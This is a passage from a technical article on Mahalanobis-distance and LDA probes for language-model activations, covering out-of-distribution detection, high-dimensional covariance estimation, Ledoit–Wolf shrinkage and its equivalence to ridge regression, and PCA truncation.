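mean of D² = (ν − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C).

Here ν is the group's mean, C is its covariance and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part measures how far the group's centre is from the reference mean, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around its centre. The hateful tweets had a centre farther from the reference mean, but they clustered so tightly that their average distance was smaller.

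To test this explanation, Saghir moved the feature points of the hateful tweets away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the reference set. AUROC rose to 0.545, though its confidence interval still included chance. Spam messages, by contrast, were more spread out than the reference messages, and pulling them together lowered AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636.

### Where real activations differ

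Activations have very unequal variances, but this alone does not change the argument, since whitening gives every direction the same variance. How well the distance separates the classes depends on how many directions they differ in, and by how much. A shift of only a quarter of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 directions gives a total shift of Δ = 16, enough for the distance to reach an AUROC of 0.97. Evidence from image networks shows that unfamiliar inputs can differ from the reference data in many directions or in relatively few.

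Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, describe a case that favours Mahalanobis distance. They revisited Kimin Lee and colleagues' test of whether images of house numbers could be detected as unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10, and compared how much the network's 512-dimensional activations varied along different directions. The house-number images varied more than the CIFAR-10 images, even along directions in which the training data hardly varied.

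Classifying the familiar images using only the 9 directions with the most variance gave 94.1% accuracy, while using the other 503 gave 20.5%. But the other 503 were better for detecting house numbers, where the distance had an AUROC of 0.941 with them, compared with 0.881 with the top 9 and 0.939 with all 512. Adding up thousands of small deviations makes sense when the unfamiliar inputs deviate in most directions.

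Ren and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. They trained a network on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs. The CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger deviations than the familiar images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but similar deviations in the rest. Those remaining directions made up a large part of the total distance, which separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.750. Using only the top 76 directions raised the AUROC to 0.797.

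The directions that carry useful information can differ between networks. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated the distance calculation in several image models with varying numbers of directions. In some models, a few high-variance directions were enough to approach the best result, while others required most of the directions. One vision transformer did best using mainly its low-variance directions.

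The basic dilution effect depends less on the Gaussian assumption. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) applies a theorem about log-concave distributions, a broad family with a single peak and fairly light tails. If such a distribution has mean zero and identity covariance, the length of a vector drawn from it concentrates near √d. Two such distributions are therefore hard to tell apart by length alone in high dimensions.

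Heavier tails tend to make the class difference even harder to detect. Whitening removes correlations, but the squared coordinates can still rise and fall together if some activations are larger overall than others. Suppose this adds a further 10% variation to D² from one example to the next. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of D² rises from 91 to about 420, and the shift of Δ = 3 becomes almost undetectable, with an AUROC of 0.51. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports such variation in several image models. In one of them, images with large activations got high distance scores whether they were familiar or not, while unfamiliar images with small activations were mistaken for familiar ones.

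### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a remedy that subtracts the variation common to all classes. They fit the usual class means and tied covariance, then fit a second Gaussian to the same data while ignoring the class labels. If D_k² is the squared distance to class k and D_b² is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

RMD(x) = min_k (D_k²(x) − D_b²(x)).

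The difference compares how well the class and background Gaussians fit the same activation. Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, it is the log of the ratio of their densities.

The subtraction works because the background covariance equals the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means. In any whitened direction where all the class means coincide, the two Gaussians are identical, so that direction adds the same amount to both distances, and the subtraction removes it. With K reference classes, at most K − 1 directions remain. In the simulation with two classes, only the first coordinate remained, and AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1. On the CIFAR-100 problem, AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811, with no need to choose how many directions to keep.

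The relative distance improved most over the plain distance in networks that had not been trained on the task. One test used BERT, an early language model, to detect user requests outside a fixed set of intents. Without fine-tuning, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative distance 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known intents, both had an AUROC of about 0.98. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes variation unrelated to the classes, which leaves less for the relative distance to subtract. Janiak and colleagues found a similar pattern in image models, where the relative distance usually did better and helped most in models without fine-tuning.

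A DNA classification task fits this explanation less well. Even after fine-tuning, a BERT-style model had an AUROC of only 0.559 with the plain distance, compared with 0.720 with the relative distance. The plain distance's AUROC had reached 0.775 early in fine-tuning and then declined.

The relative distance needs a background that differs from the reference class. If there is only one reference class and the background Gaussian comes from the same examples, the two distances are identical and every input scores zero. A one-class probe therefore needs a separate background set. An unlabelled set can be enough if it contains the second class. Suppose half of the background examples come from the reference class and half from a second class at separation Δ. Writing t for the first whitened coordinate, measured from the reference mean, the relative distance becomes

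t² − (t − Δ/2)² / (1 + Δ²/4).

Because all the other coordinates cancel, this score's AUROC doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With Δ = 3 and known parameters, it is 0.98, practically the same as the linear probe's. The researcher needs to know which examples belong to the reference set, but doesn't need labels for the background.

The subtraction also removes any evidence that lies in the cancelled directions. If an unfamiliar input differs from the reference data only in directions where the class means coincide, its relative distance will look ordinary. This is a risk for anomalies like the house numbers, which stood out in directions that carried little information about the classes.

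The relative distance does not distinguish two reference classes either. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, its AUROC is 0.5, by the same reflection argument as for the minimum distance.

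## Estimating a covariance matrix with thousands of dimensions

LDA uses the difference between the class means. If both classes are Gaussian with the same known covariance, no other probe classifies them more accurately. In practice, though, researchers have to estimate the covariance. A symmetric matrix with 4,096 rows has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 free entries. A training set of 2,000 statements, with one 4,096-dimensional activation each, supplies 8,192,000 numbers, fewer than the matrix has free entries. Computing the Mahalanobis distance also requires inverting the matrix, which magnifies some estimation errors far more than others.

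### Fewer samples than dimensions

A set of n activations spans at most n − 1 directions once its mean is subtracted. The sample covariance of 1,000 reference examples in 4,096 dimensions therefore has at least 3,097 zero eigenvalues. The distance formula divides by each eigenvalue, so D² is undefined.

One workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives the other directions a weight of zero. A new activation that differs from the reference mean only in those directions then has a distance of zero, however far away it is. The reference examples normally all get the same squared distance, (n − 1)²/n, which is 998 for n = 1,000, so their distances can't be used to tell which examples are typical.

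With slightly more samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix is invertible but unreliable. Chi and Lange (2013) note in *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* that small changes in the data can still cause disproportionately large changes in the estimate.

Distances measured on the training examples also remain misleading. With 8,192 Gaussian reference examples in 4,096 dimensions, their average D² is about 4,096, as it should be, but new examples from the same distribution average about 8,200. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of the training distances would flag nearly all new examples, so the threshold has to come from held-out examples.

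### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so that every direction has variance 1. If we pick a direction in advance and estimate its variance from 8,192 Gaussian examples, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.6%. But the eigenvectors of the sample covariance depend on the data. The first is the direction in which the sample varies most, and the last is the direction in which it varies least. With thousands of dimensions, the sample variances along these two directions can be far from 1.

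The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes how far. Let d and n grow together with their ratio d/n fixed at γ < 1. The eigenvalues then spread over the interval from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)², with density

f(λ) = √((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2πγλ).

For γ = 0.5, or two samples per dimension, the sample eigenvalues range from 0.09 to 2.91, even though every true eigenvalue is 1. With ten samples per dimension the range is 0.47 to 1.73, and with a hundred it is 0.81 to 1.21. The effect also appears in small problems. When Chi and Lange repeatedly drew samples from a 10-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance, the largest sample eigenvalues tended to be above 1 and the smallest below it.

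Inverting the matrix gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample underestimated. At γ = 0.5, the weights 1/λ range from 0.34 to 11.7, when every direction should have a weight of 1.

When a method uses the plain inverse of the sample covariance, unequal variances do not affect its estimation error. If the true covariance is Σ, the sample covariance equals Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance of the data after whitening with Σ. The estimated distance is then zᵀW⁻¹z, where z is the activation whitened the same way, so the error depends on W and not on Σ. Activations concentrated in a few directions therefore do not need fewer samples. Raudys (1998), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers*, points out that the accuracy of LDA also depends on the full number of dimensions, even when most of the variation lies in a few of them.

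### What estimation costs LDA

There is a simple formula for the resulting error rate. Take two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, separation Δ and n/2 training examples each. With known parameters, LDA misclassifies a share Φ(−Δ/2) of new examples. With estimated means and covariance, the error rate approaches

Φ( −(Δ/2) · √(1 − γ) / √(1 + 4γ/Δ²) )

as d and n grow with γ = d/n < 1. The formula follows from a theorem that Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, prove for classes of any size. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive an equivalent result and credit the original to Deev in 1970 and Raudys in 1972.

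Raudys gives an example with 100 dimensions, 200 training examples per class and an ideal error of 3%. Estimation raises the error to 5.8%, which the formula reproduces.

The table applies the formula to d = 4,096 and Δ = 3. The third and fourth columns show the error if the researcher has to estimate only the means or only the covariance.

| Samples n | γ | Means estimated | Covariance estimated | Both estimated | AUROC, both estimated |
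|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.98 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0.98 |
| 40,960 | 0.10 | 7.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 0.98 |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 8.7% | 14.4% | 16.9% | 0.91 |
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 10.3% | 32.7% | 35.2% | 0.70 |

With ten samples per dimension, estimation adds little error. With two samples per dimension, the error is two and a half times the ideal, and most of the increase comes from estimating the covariance.

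The factor 1/√(1 + 4γ/Δ²) is the loss from estimating the means. In whitened coordinates, sampling error adds noise with variance 4/n to each coordinate of the estimated shift. Over d coordinates, this adds 4γ to the shift's squared length, making it about Δ² + 4γ, of which only Δ² comes from the true difference. A difference-in-means probe has a similar loss.

The factor √(1 − γ) is the cost of estimating the covariance, and it comes from the uneven weights. Suppose the true covariance is the identity and the means are known. The estimated LDA direction is then W⁻¹δ instead of δ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

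δᵀW⁻¹δ / √(δᵀW⁻²δ).

The sample eigenvectors have no particular relation to δ, so this is approximately Δ times the average of 1/λ, divided by the square root of the average of 1/λ². If all the eigenvalues were equal, the averages would cancel and leave Δ. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the averages are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ)³, which gives Δ√(1 − γ), a 29% loss of separation at γ = 0.5.

A larger difference between the classes makes up for noise in the means, but the covariance factor does not depend on Δ. With Δ = 6 and n = 8,192, the ideal error is 0.13%. Estimating only the means raises it to 0.18%, while estimating the means and the covariance raises it to about 2%.

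The one-class distance loses the same factor, but its AUROC is already close to chance at Δ = 3, so estimating the covariance from 8,192 reference examples lowers it only from 0.53 to 0.52.

Unequal class sizes create a further problem for the threshold. Sampling error in an estimated mean makes that mean look farther from new examples, and a smaller class has a noisier mean. If 6,144 of the 8,192 training examples come from one class and 2,048 from the other, Wang and Jiang's theorem gives an error of 14% on the larger class and 21% on the smaller one at Δ = 3. They derive a correction to the threshold that brings both to about 18%. The correction doesn't change AUROC, because the examples keep the same ranking.

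### Why more data can make the error worse

As n falls towards d, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and its inverse grows without limit. At n = 4,500, the largest weight is more than 470 times what it should be. At n = d, the formula gives an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing.

With still fewer samples, the pseudo-inverse reduces the damage. It drops the directions in which the sample has no variance, and the smallest eigenvalue among the remaining directions moves away from zero again. If the true covariance is the identity, the calculation above still works with zero weight on the dropped directions, and the factor √(1 − γ) becomes √(γ − 1)/γ for γ > 1.

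The next table shows the results for d = 4,096 and Δ = 3, alongside those for the difference-in-means probe.

| Samples n | LDA error | Difference-in-means error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 18% |
| 2,400 | 29% | 13% |
| 4,096 | 50% | 11% |
| 8,192 | 17% | 9% |

LDA improves up to about 2,400 examples, gets worse until n reaches d, and then improves again. It needs about 5,000 examples to match its error at 2,400. A researcher who tested only those two sizes might conclude that the extra data made no difference.

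In cross-validation, the relevant n is the number of examples used in each fit, not the size of the whole dataset. *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso* (2009) gives an example in which the error of the lasso, a regression method that penalises large weights, peaked when the number of observations in each cross-validation fit matched the number of variables. For an unregularised LDA probe with 4,096 dimensions and ten-fold cross-validation, the worst dataset size would be about 4,550 examples, because each fit would use about 4,096 of them.

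### When it pays to ignore correlations

In the last table, difference-in-means performs best at every sample size because the true covariance is the identity, so there are no correlations to correct for. LDA still has to estimate 8.4 million numbers for the covariance, and the errors in those estimates worsen its performance. When the dimensions are correlated, correcting for the correlations can make up for this loss.

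In the earlier two-dimensional example, correcting for a correlation of 0.8 raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2 to 3.33. If the correction offers the same potential gain in 4,096 dimensions, and we count only the error from estimating the covariance, LDA achieves a ratio of 3.33 × √(1 − γ). This falls to 2, the uncorrected ratio, at γ = 0.64, which corresponds to 6,400 examples. The correction helps only when there are more examples than that, and below that number it makes the ratio worse. The potential gain depends on the direction of the class difference. According to *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010), a rule that ignores correlations matches LDA with known parameters only when δ is an eigenvector of the covariance.

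Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, studied classification with far more dimensions than samples. They had noticed that rules assuming independent features often beat LDA in texture classification, and other researchers had reported the same for gene expression data. They compared LDA using the pseudo-inverse with an "independence rule", which keeps the variance of each coordinate but sets all covariances to zero. This rule is the same as difference-in-means on standardised data.

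Their theorem covers problems with separation at least c and a true covariance whose eigenvalues stay between fixed positive limits. The worst-case error of LDA over these problems tends to 50% as d/n goes to infinity. The proof uses an identity covariance, for which the pseudo-inverse keeps only about n randomly oriented directions out of d. These directions contain about n/d of the squared distance between the means, or 2.4% with 100 samples and 4,096 dimensions.

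The worst-case error of the independence rule has a limit of

Φ( −c√K / (1 + K) ),

provided that log(d)/n goes to zero. Here K is the largest possible ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the true correlation matrix. For c = 3, the limit is 6.7% when K = 1, 19% when K = 10 and 38% when K = 100. Bickel and Levina roughly estimated a ratio of 30 for a set of leukaemia data on which the independence rule did much better than LDA.

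This guarantee also requires accurate estimates of the class means from few samples. Bickel and Levina obtain them by assuming that the means are small in all but a limited number of coordinates and shrinking the estimates accordingly. Wang and Jiang show that, without such an assumption, noise in the estimated means makes the classifier's error tend to 50% as d/n grows, even with the true covariance.

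The guarantee weakens quickly if the coordinates share a common source of variation. If every pair of 4,096 coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, K is about 456 and the worst-case error for c = 3 is 44%. But a particular problem can be much easier than the worst case, as Raudys shows with two further calculations. Both assume 100 dimensions and an ideal error of 3%, and use the nearest-mean rule, which classifies along the difference in means.

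In one of them, all the coordinates are positively correlated and the classes differ along the direction with the most variance. Five examples per class are enough for an error of 3.2%. In the other, the classes differ along a direction with almost no variance. The difference is so small that noise in the other 99 directions hides it, and the error is 49.7% even with 200 examples per class. LDA with 200 examples per class has an error of 5.8% in both.

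Dobriban and Wager compare the worst cases for LDA and the independence rule, assuming that the class difference is spread randomly over the coordinates. They fix the size of the difference and the average variance, and let the eigenvalues otherwise vary. LDA does worst when the covariance is the identity, because correcting for the covariance then adds estimation error without any benefit. The independence rule does worst when the variances are as unequal as the limits allow.

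LDA beat projection onto δ on Lee, Seo and Lim's hallucination data, which suggests that correcting for covariance can help on activations. But their LDA used a stabilised covariance estimate, which avoids the worst of the errors described here. The 50% limit for LDA also does not apply to such estimates. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that Bickel and Levina's proof relies on the directions missing from the pseudo-inverse, so it does not extend to covariance estimates whose eigenvalues are all positive.

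### Why separate covariances need far more data

QDA estimates each class's covariance matrix from that class's examples alone. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 examples split evenly between two classes, a tied covariance matrix has two examples per dimension, but each separate matrix has only one and is singular.

The bigger problem is that the errors no longer cancel. With a tied covariance, the quadratic term cancels however inaccurate the estimate is. With separate estimates S₀ and S₁, the difference between the squared distances contains

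xᵀ(S₀⁻¹ − S₁⁻¹)x.

This quadratic term should be zero if the true covariances are equal, but the two estimates come from different examples, so their errors are independent and don't generally cancel. *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (Cohen, Oz and Levi, 2024) gives the resulting error for classes with the same mean. To a first approximation, sampling adds √(d/N) times the difference between two random matrices to the quadratic term, where N is the number of samples per class.

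The noise adds up over all the dimensions. Suppose two classes have the same covariance and a separation of Δ = 3, with 40,960 training examples each. On average, D₀² − D₁² is about 20 higher in one class than in the other, but the leftover quadratic term varies across examples with a standard deviation of about 47. QDA therefore has an AUROC of about 0.62, compared with 0.98 for LDA fitted to the same examples.

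For large samples, the variance of the leftover term is about 4d²/m, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of examples per class. Keeping this variance small therefore requires m to grow with the square of d. In this example, QDA would need about 2.8 million examples per class to reach an AUROC of 0.95.

Yang and Cheng (2018), in *Quadratic Discriminant Analysis under Moderate Dimension*, find that QDA can do as badly as random guessing when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples, even if the classes differ substantially. *High-Dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis under Spiked Covariance Model* (2020) attributes the limited use of QDA in high dimensions to its sensitivity to errors in the covariance estimates.

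Even when the class covariances really do differ, errors in estimating them can make QDA perform much worse. For example, suppose two classes have equal means, but one has 10% more variance in each of 4,096 directions. QDA would separate them almost perfectly if the covariances were known, but when they are estimated from 40,960 examples per class, its AUROC is about 0.73.

### Tokens are not independent samples

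All these sample sizes are for independent examples. Dobriban and Wager list independence among their model's assumptions and suggest studying how much the results depend on it. Fitting a probe to every token of 1,000 texts, each 200 tokens long, gives 200,000 activations and an apparent γ of 0.02. But these activations are not independent, because tokens in the same text share a topic, a style and much of their context.

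A standard formula from survey statistics shows the effect on the estimated mean. If a share ρ of the variance along some direction is common to all the tokens of a text, then n tokens from texts of length T are worth only

n / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 200,000 tokens are worth about 9,600.

Differences between the averages of 1,000 texts span at most 999 dimensions, however long the texts are. If the probe averages each text into one activation, the sample size is 1,000 and the covariance is singular. Using every token instead can make the matrix invertible, because tokens also vary within each text, so the software may give no warning that the sample misses most of the ways in which texts can differ.

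## Shrinkage, truncation and the link to ridge regression

A few thousand labelled statements are too few to estimate a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix well, but a researcher can replace the sample covariance S with something simpler. Each replacement removes noise but adds bias, which helps or hurts depending on where the class difference lies. The most common replacement also turns LDA into ridge regression, an ordinary linear probe, which changes what a comparison between "Mahalanobis" and "linear" can show.

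### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

S_α = (1 − α)S + αmI, with m = tr(S)/d.

Here m is the average variance per dimension, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the earlier logistic penalty α). Shrinkage leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and replaces each eigenvalue λⱼ with (1 − α)λⱼ + αm. Any α above zero makes every eigenvalue positive, so the matrix is invertible even with fewer examples than dimensions.

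In the earlier example with two samples per dimension and a true covariance equal to the identity, the sample eigenvalues ranged from 0.09 to 2.91. Shrinkage with α = 0.5 narrows that range to 0.54 to 1.96 and reduces the largest weight in the inverse from 11.7 to 1.8.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, showed how to choose α from the data. They measure the error of an estimate by adding up its squared errors over all the entries of the matrix. Let a² be the squared distance between the true covariance and the target mI, and let b² be the expected squared error of S. Treating m as known, the mixture has an expected squared error of

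α²a² + (1 − α)²b².

The first term is bias and the second is sampling noise. The sum is smallest at α = b²/(a² + b²).

A researcher knows neither a² nor b², but can estimate both. Their sum is the expected squared distance between S and the target, which the data give directly. For b², Ledoit and Wolf use the fact that S is an average of n matrices, one for each example. The more these matrices scatter around S, the less reliable their average is:

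b² ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ − S‖²,

where μ is the sample mean. The method needs no cross-validation and doesn't assume that the data are Gaussian.

For Gaussian data in high dimensions, b² is close to γm², where γ = d/n. This gives a rule of thumb,

α ≈ γ / (γ + v),

where v is the variance of the true eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean. If all directions have the same variance, v is zero and α is close to 1. If a few directions have most of the variance, v is large and the formula shrinks very little.

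The shrunken eigenvalues are closer together than the true eigenvalues. Ledoit and Wolf explain that this is deliberate, because the sample eigenvectors are wrong too. The direction in which the sample varies least is rarely the direction of least true variance, so a good estimate should not give it an extreme eigenvalue.

### From LDA to difference-in-means

The shrunken LDA probe has the direction S_α⁻¹δ. At α = 0 this is plug-in LDA. At α = 1 the matrix is mI, so the direction is δ/m, which gives the difference-in-means probe. Intermediate values of α partly correct for the covariance.

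Two uncorrelated directions are enough to show the bias. Suppose the wide direction has a within-class variance of 100, the narrow one has a variance of 1, and the researcher knows both exactly. In the first problem, the class means differ by 10 along the wide direction (1 standard deviation) and by 3 along the narrow one (3 standard deviations). In the second, they differ by 30 along the wide direction (3 standard deviations) and by 1 along the narrow one (1 standard deviation). The table gives the probe's signal-to-noise ratio.

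| α | Difference mostly in the narrow direction | Difference mostly in the wide direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.01 | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 3.05 |
| 1 (difference-in-means) | 1.09 | 3.00 |

In the left column, full shrinkage lowers AUROC from 0.99 to 0.78. The average variance is 50.5, so even α = 0.1 raises the narrow direction's estimated variance to almost six times its true value, and the probe gives that direction too little weight. In the right column, shrinkage barely lowers AUROC.

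With real samples, this bias must be weighed against the reduction in noise. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, simulated both situations with three classes, 40 training examples and a hundredfold range of variances, using cross-validation to choose the amount of shrinkage. In 20 dimensions, with the class differences concentrated in low-variance directions, his method misclassified 27% of new examples and LDA misclassified 24%. With the differences in high-variance directions, his method misclassified 14% and LDA again misclassified 24%.

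With 40 dimensions and 40 training examples, shrinkage had lower error than LDA in both cases. It misclassified 39% when the classes differed along low-variance directions and 18% when they differed along high-variance ones. LDA misclassified nearly 60% in each case, close to the 67% expected from random guessing. The sample covariance is so poor here that even a badly biased replacement improves on it.

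### Shrunken LDA is ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear function to numerical targets by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. To use it as a classifier, set yᵢ = +1 for examples of class 1 and −1 for class 0, and subtract the averages x̄ and ȳ from the activations and the labels. Ridge regression then minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (w·(xᵢ − x̄) − (yᵢ − ȳ))² + r‖w‖²,

where r is the strength of the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives

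(S_total + rI) w = 2π₀π₁δ,

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two classes. The right-hand side is the covariance between the activations and the labels.

This solution contains the total covariance, whereas LDA uses the within-class covariance S. They are related by S_total = S + π₀π₁δδᵀ, which for equal classes is the formula with ¼δδᵀ given earlier. The Sherman–Morrison formula describes how such an added term changes an inverse. For an invertible symmetric matrix A and a number c,

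(A + cδδᵀ)⁻¹δ = A⁻¹δ / (1 + c δᵀA⁻¹δ).

The added term only rescales the result. Putting A = S + rI and c = π₀π₁ gives

w = [2π₀π₁ / (1 + π₀π₁ δᵀ(S + rI)⁻¹δ)] × (S + rI)⁻¹δ.

The bracket is a positive number, so w points along (S + rI)⁻¹δ. The shrunken covariance is S_α = (1 − α)(S + rI) with

r = αm/(1 − α),

so S_α⁻¹δ points the same way. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) proves the same correspondence from the least-squares equations.

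A probe is therefore a ridge classifier if it fits two means and a tied covariance, shrinks the covariance towards the identity, and scores activations by D₀² − D₁². With matching α and r, the probe and ridge regression rank every example identically. The 8.4 million covariance entries affect the score only through a vector of 4,096 weights. With 1,000 training examples, a ridge solver can find that vector by solving 1,000 equations, without forming the covariance matrix.

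Some implementations add a fixed constant to the diagonal of the covariance. *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2016) likens this to ridge regression because it raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. The effect of that constant depends on the scale of the activations. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variances were about 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at least 4,000 for Gemma-3-12B. Adding 1 to the diagonal therefore corresponds to α = 0.99 in Llama, which is practically the difference-in-means probe, and to α = 0.00025 in Gemma, which is practically plug-in LDA.

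### What still separates it from logistic regression

Ridge and logistic regression can draw the same boundaries and use the same penalty ‖w‖², but they minimise different measures of error, or losses. Ridge regression uses squared error, which penalises an example for being too far on the correct side. For an example with target +1, scores of 3 and −1 both have a squared error of 4, while their logistic losses are 0.05 and 1.31. A few extreme activations can therefore pull a ridge probe away from a boundary that already classified them correctly, while a logistic probe responds mainly to examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

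This difference has no effect on the direction if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited, as Marks and Tegmark showed. The difference also disappears when the penalty is very strong, because the logistic weights are then close to zero and every example has nearly the same influence as the others in its class. The direction then approaches δ, as it does for ridge. The two methods diverge as the penalty weakens. With more dimensions than examples, ridge approaches the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1, and logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest margin.

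The intercepts can differ too. LDA and ridge both put the threshold at the midpoint between the class means when the classes are the same size, but otherwise their thresholds generally differ. A poor intercept can lower accuracy without changing AUROC.

How the penalty is tuned may matter more than either. Many pipelines set α for the Mahalanobis probe with the Ledoit–Wolf formula but choose C for the logistic probe by searching over held-out examples. Changing C alone moved the mean AUROC of Lee, Seo and Lim's logistic probes by 0.022, and the gap between their best logistic probes and LDA was 0.032. A fair comparison would tune both probes by the same criterion.

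### An accurate covariance can make a worse classifier

The Ledoit–Wolf formula minimises the squared error in the estimated covariance matrix. The large eigenvalues dominate that error, but LDA needs an accurate inverse of the matrix, where the small eigenvalues matter most.

Suppose there are 8,192 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, and 1% of the directions hold half of the variance. With m = 1, these 41 or so directions each have a variance of about 50, and the others have about 0.5. Then v is about 24, and the rule of thumb gives α ≈ 0.02. After this shrinkage, the smallest estimated variances are still about eight times too small.

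*Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (Lolas, 2020) derives the error of LDA for any adjustment of the sample eigenvalues, assuming the class difference is spread randomly over all the dimensions. If we ignore the noise in the class means, the formula gives the following results for Δ = 3.

| α | Share of the separation Δ kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
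| 0 | 71% | 0.93 |
| 0.02 (Ledoit–Wolf) | 75% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.94 |

At α = 0.8, the estimated variance of the widest directions drops from about 50 to about 11, making the covariance estimate very poor. But the classifier already gives those directions little weight, and steadier weights on the other 99% of directions improve it greatly.

Much of the problem comes from using a single α for every eigenvalue. Chi and Lange observe that this kind of shrinkage improves only marginally on the sample covariance when the true eigenvalues are widely spread, as they are here. Methods that adjust each eigenvalue separately can do better. Chi and Lange describe one that raises the smallest eigenvalues to a floor, lowers the largest to a ceiling and leaves the rest unchanged.

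Lolas shows that, with this extra freedom, the best separate adjustment for estimating the covariance is also close to the best one for classification when the class difference is large relative to the noise in the means. When the difference is small, another adjustment may classify better. In his numerical comparison, with 0.75 dimensions per sample and half of the directions far more variable than the rest, the separate adjustments did slightly better than ridge-style shrinkage with the best possible penalty, and plain LDA did worst.

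The more direct remedy is to choose α by classification performance. Friedman objected in 1988 that none of the error measures then in use for covariance estimates had anything to do with misclassification, so he minimised the cross-validated classification error instead. In the example above, that search could find α = 0.8. However, *Coupled Regularized Sample Covariance Matrix Estimator for Multiple Classes* reports that tuning for covariance error performed comparably to cross-validation on three real datasets and took much less time.

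The cross-validated error used to select α is a poor estimate of the finished probe's error, so a separate test set is needed to measure it. In Friedman's simulations, the lowest cross-validated error was typically about 20% below the error on new data, because he had picked the setting that minimised it. It was also almost uncorrelated with the actual error from one training sample to the next.

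### Diagonal covariances

Bickel and Levina's independence rule uses a diagonal covariance, which has 4,096 numbers to estimate instead of the full matrix's 8.4 million, so estimation noise is rarely a problem. But the bias from ignoring correlations doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, faced this trade-off when testing whether given texts had been in a language model's training data. They needed the covariance of a model's prediction errors at 128 token positions, and used 484 retrained copies of the model to get a reliable reference matrix. As they added copies, the diagonal estimate stayed far from the reference. An estimate shrunk towards the identity was more accurate with few copies and eventually matched the reference. The prediction errors had far fewer dimensions than activations have, but the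 trade-off is the same.

A milder option is to shrink towards the diagonal matrix of variances instead of the identity. Friedman points out that standardising the coordinates and then shrinking towards the identity does the same thing. Standardising therefore changes the result of LDA with shrinkage, although it makes no difference to plain LDA.

### Keeping only the leading principal components

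Principal component analysis (PCA) sorts directions by variance. A researcher can keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, project the activations onto them and fit the Mahalanobis probe in k dimensions. With 2,000 examples and k = 50, there are 40 examples per dimension, so the covariance estimate is stable.

Ridge multiplies the LDA weight on the jth eigenvector by λⱼ/(λⱼ + r), which falls smoothly as the variance λⱼ gets smaller. PCA multiplies it by 1 for the first k eigenvectors and by 0 for the rest. Both favour high-variance directions, but ridge can still use a strong signal in a low-variance direction that PCA discards.

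In the two-direction example, keeping only the wide direction lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.16 to 1 if the difference lies mostly in the narrow direction, but only to 3 if it lies mostly in the wide one. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't distinguish these cases. If the researcher computes the components from the pooled data, the difference between the class means adds some variance. But in the first case it raises the narrow direction's variance only from 1 to 3.25, far below the wide direction's 125.

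Choosing k by held-out classification performance guards against a bad cut-off. It doesn't help if the useful direction ranks thousandth, because the probe would then also have to keep the 999 directions above it.

### Robust covariances

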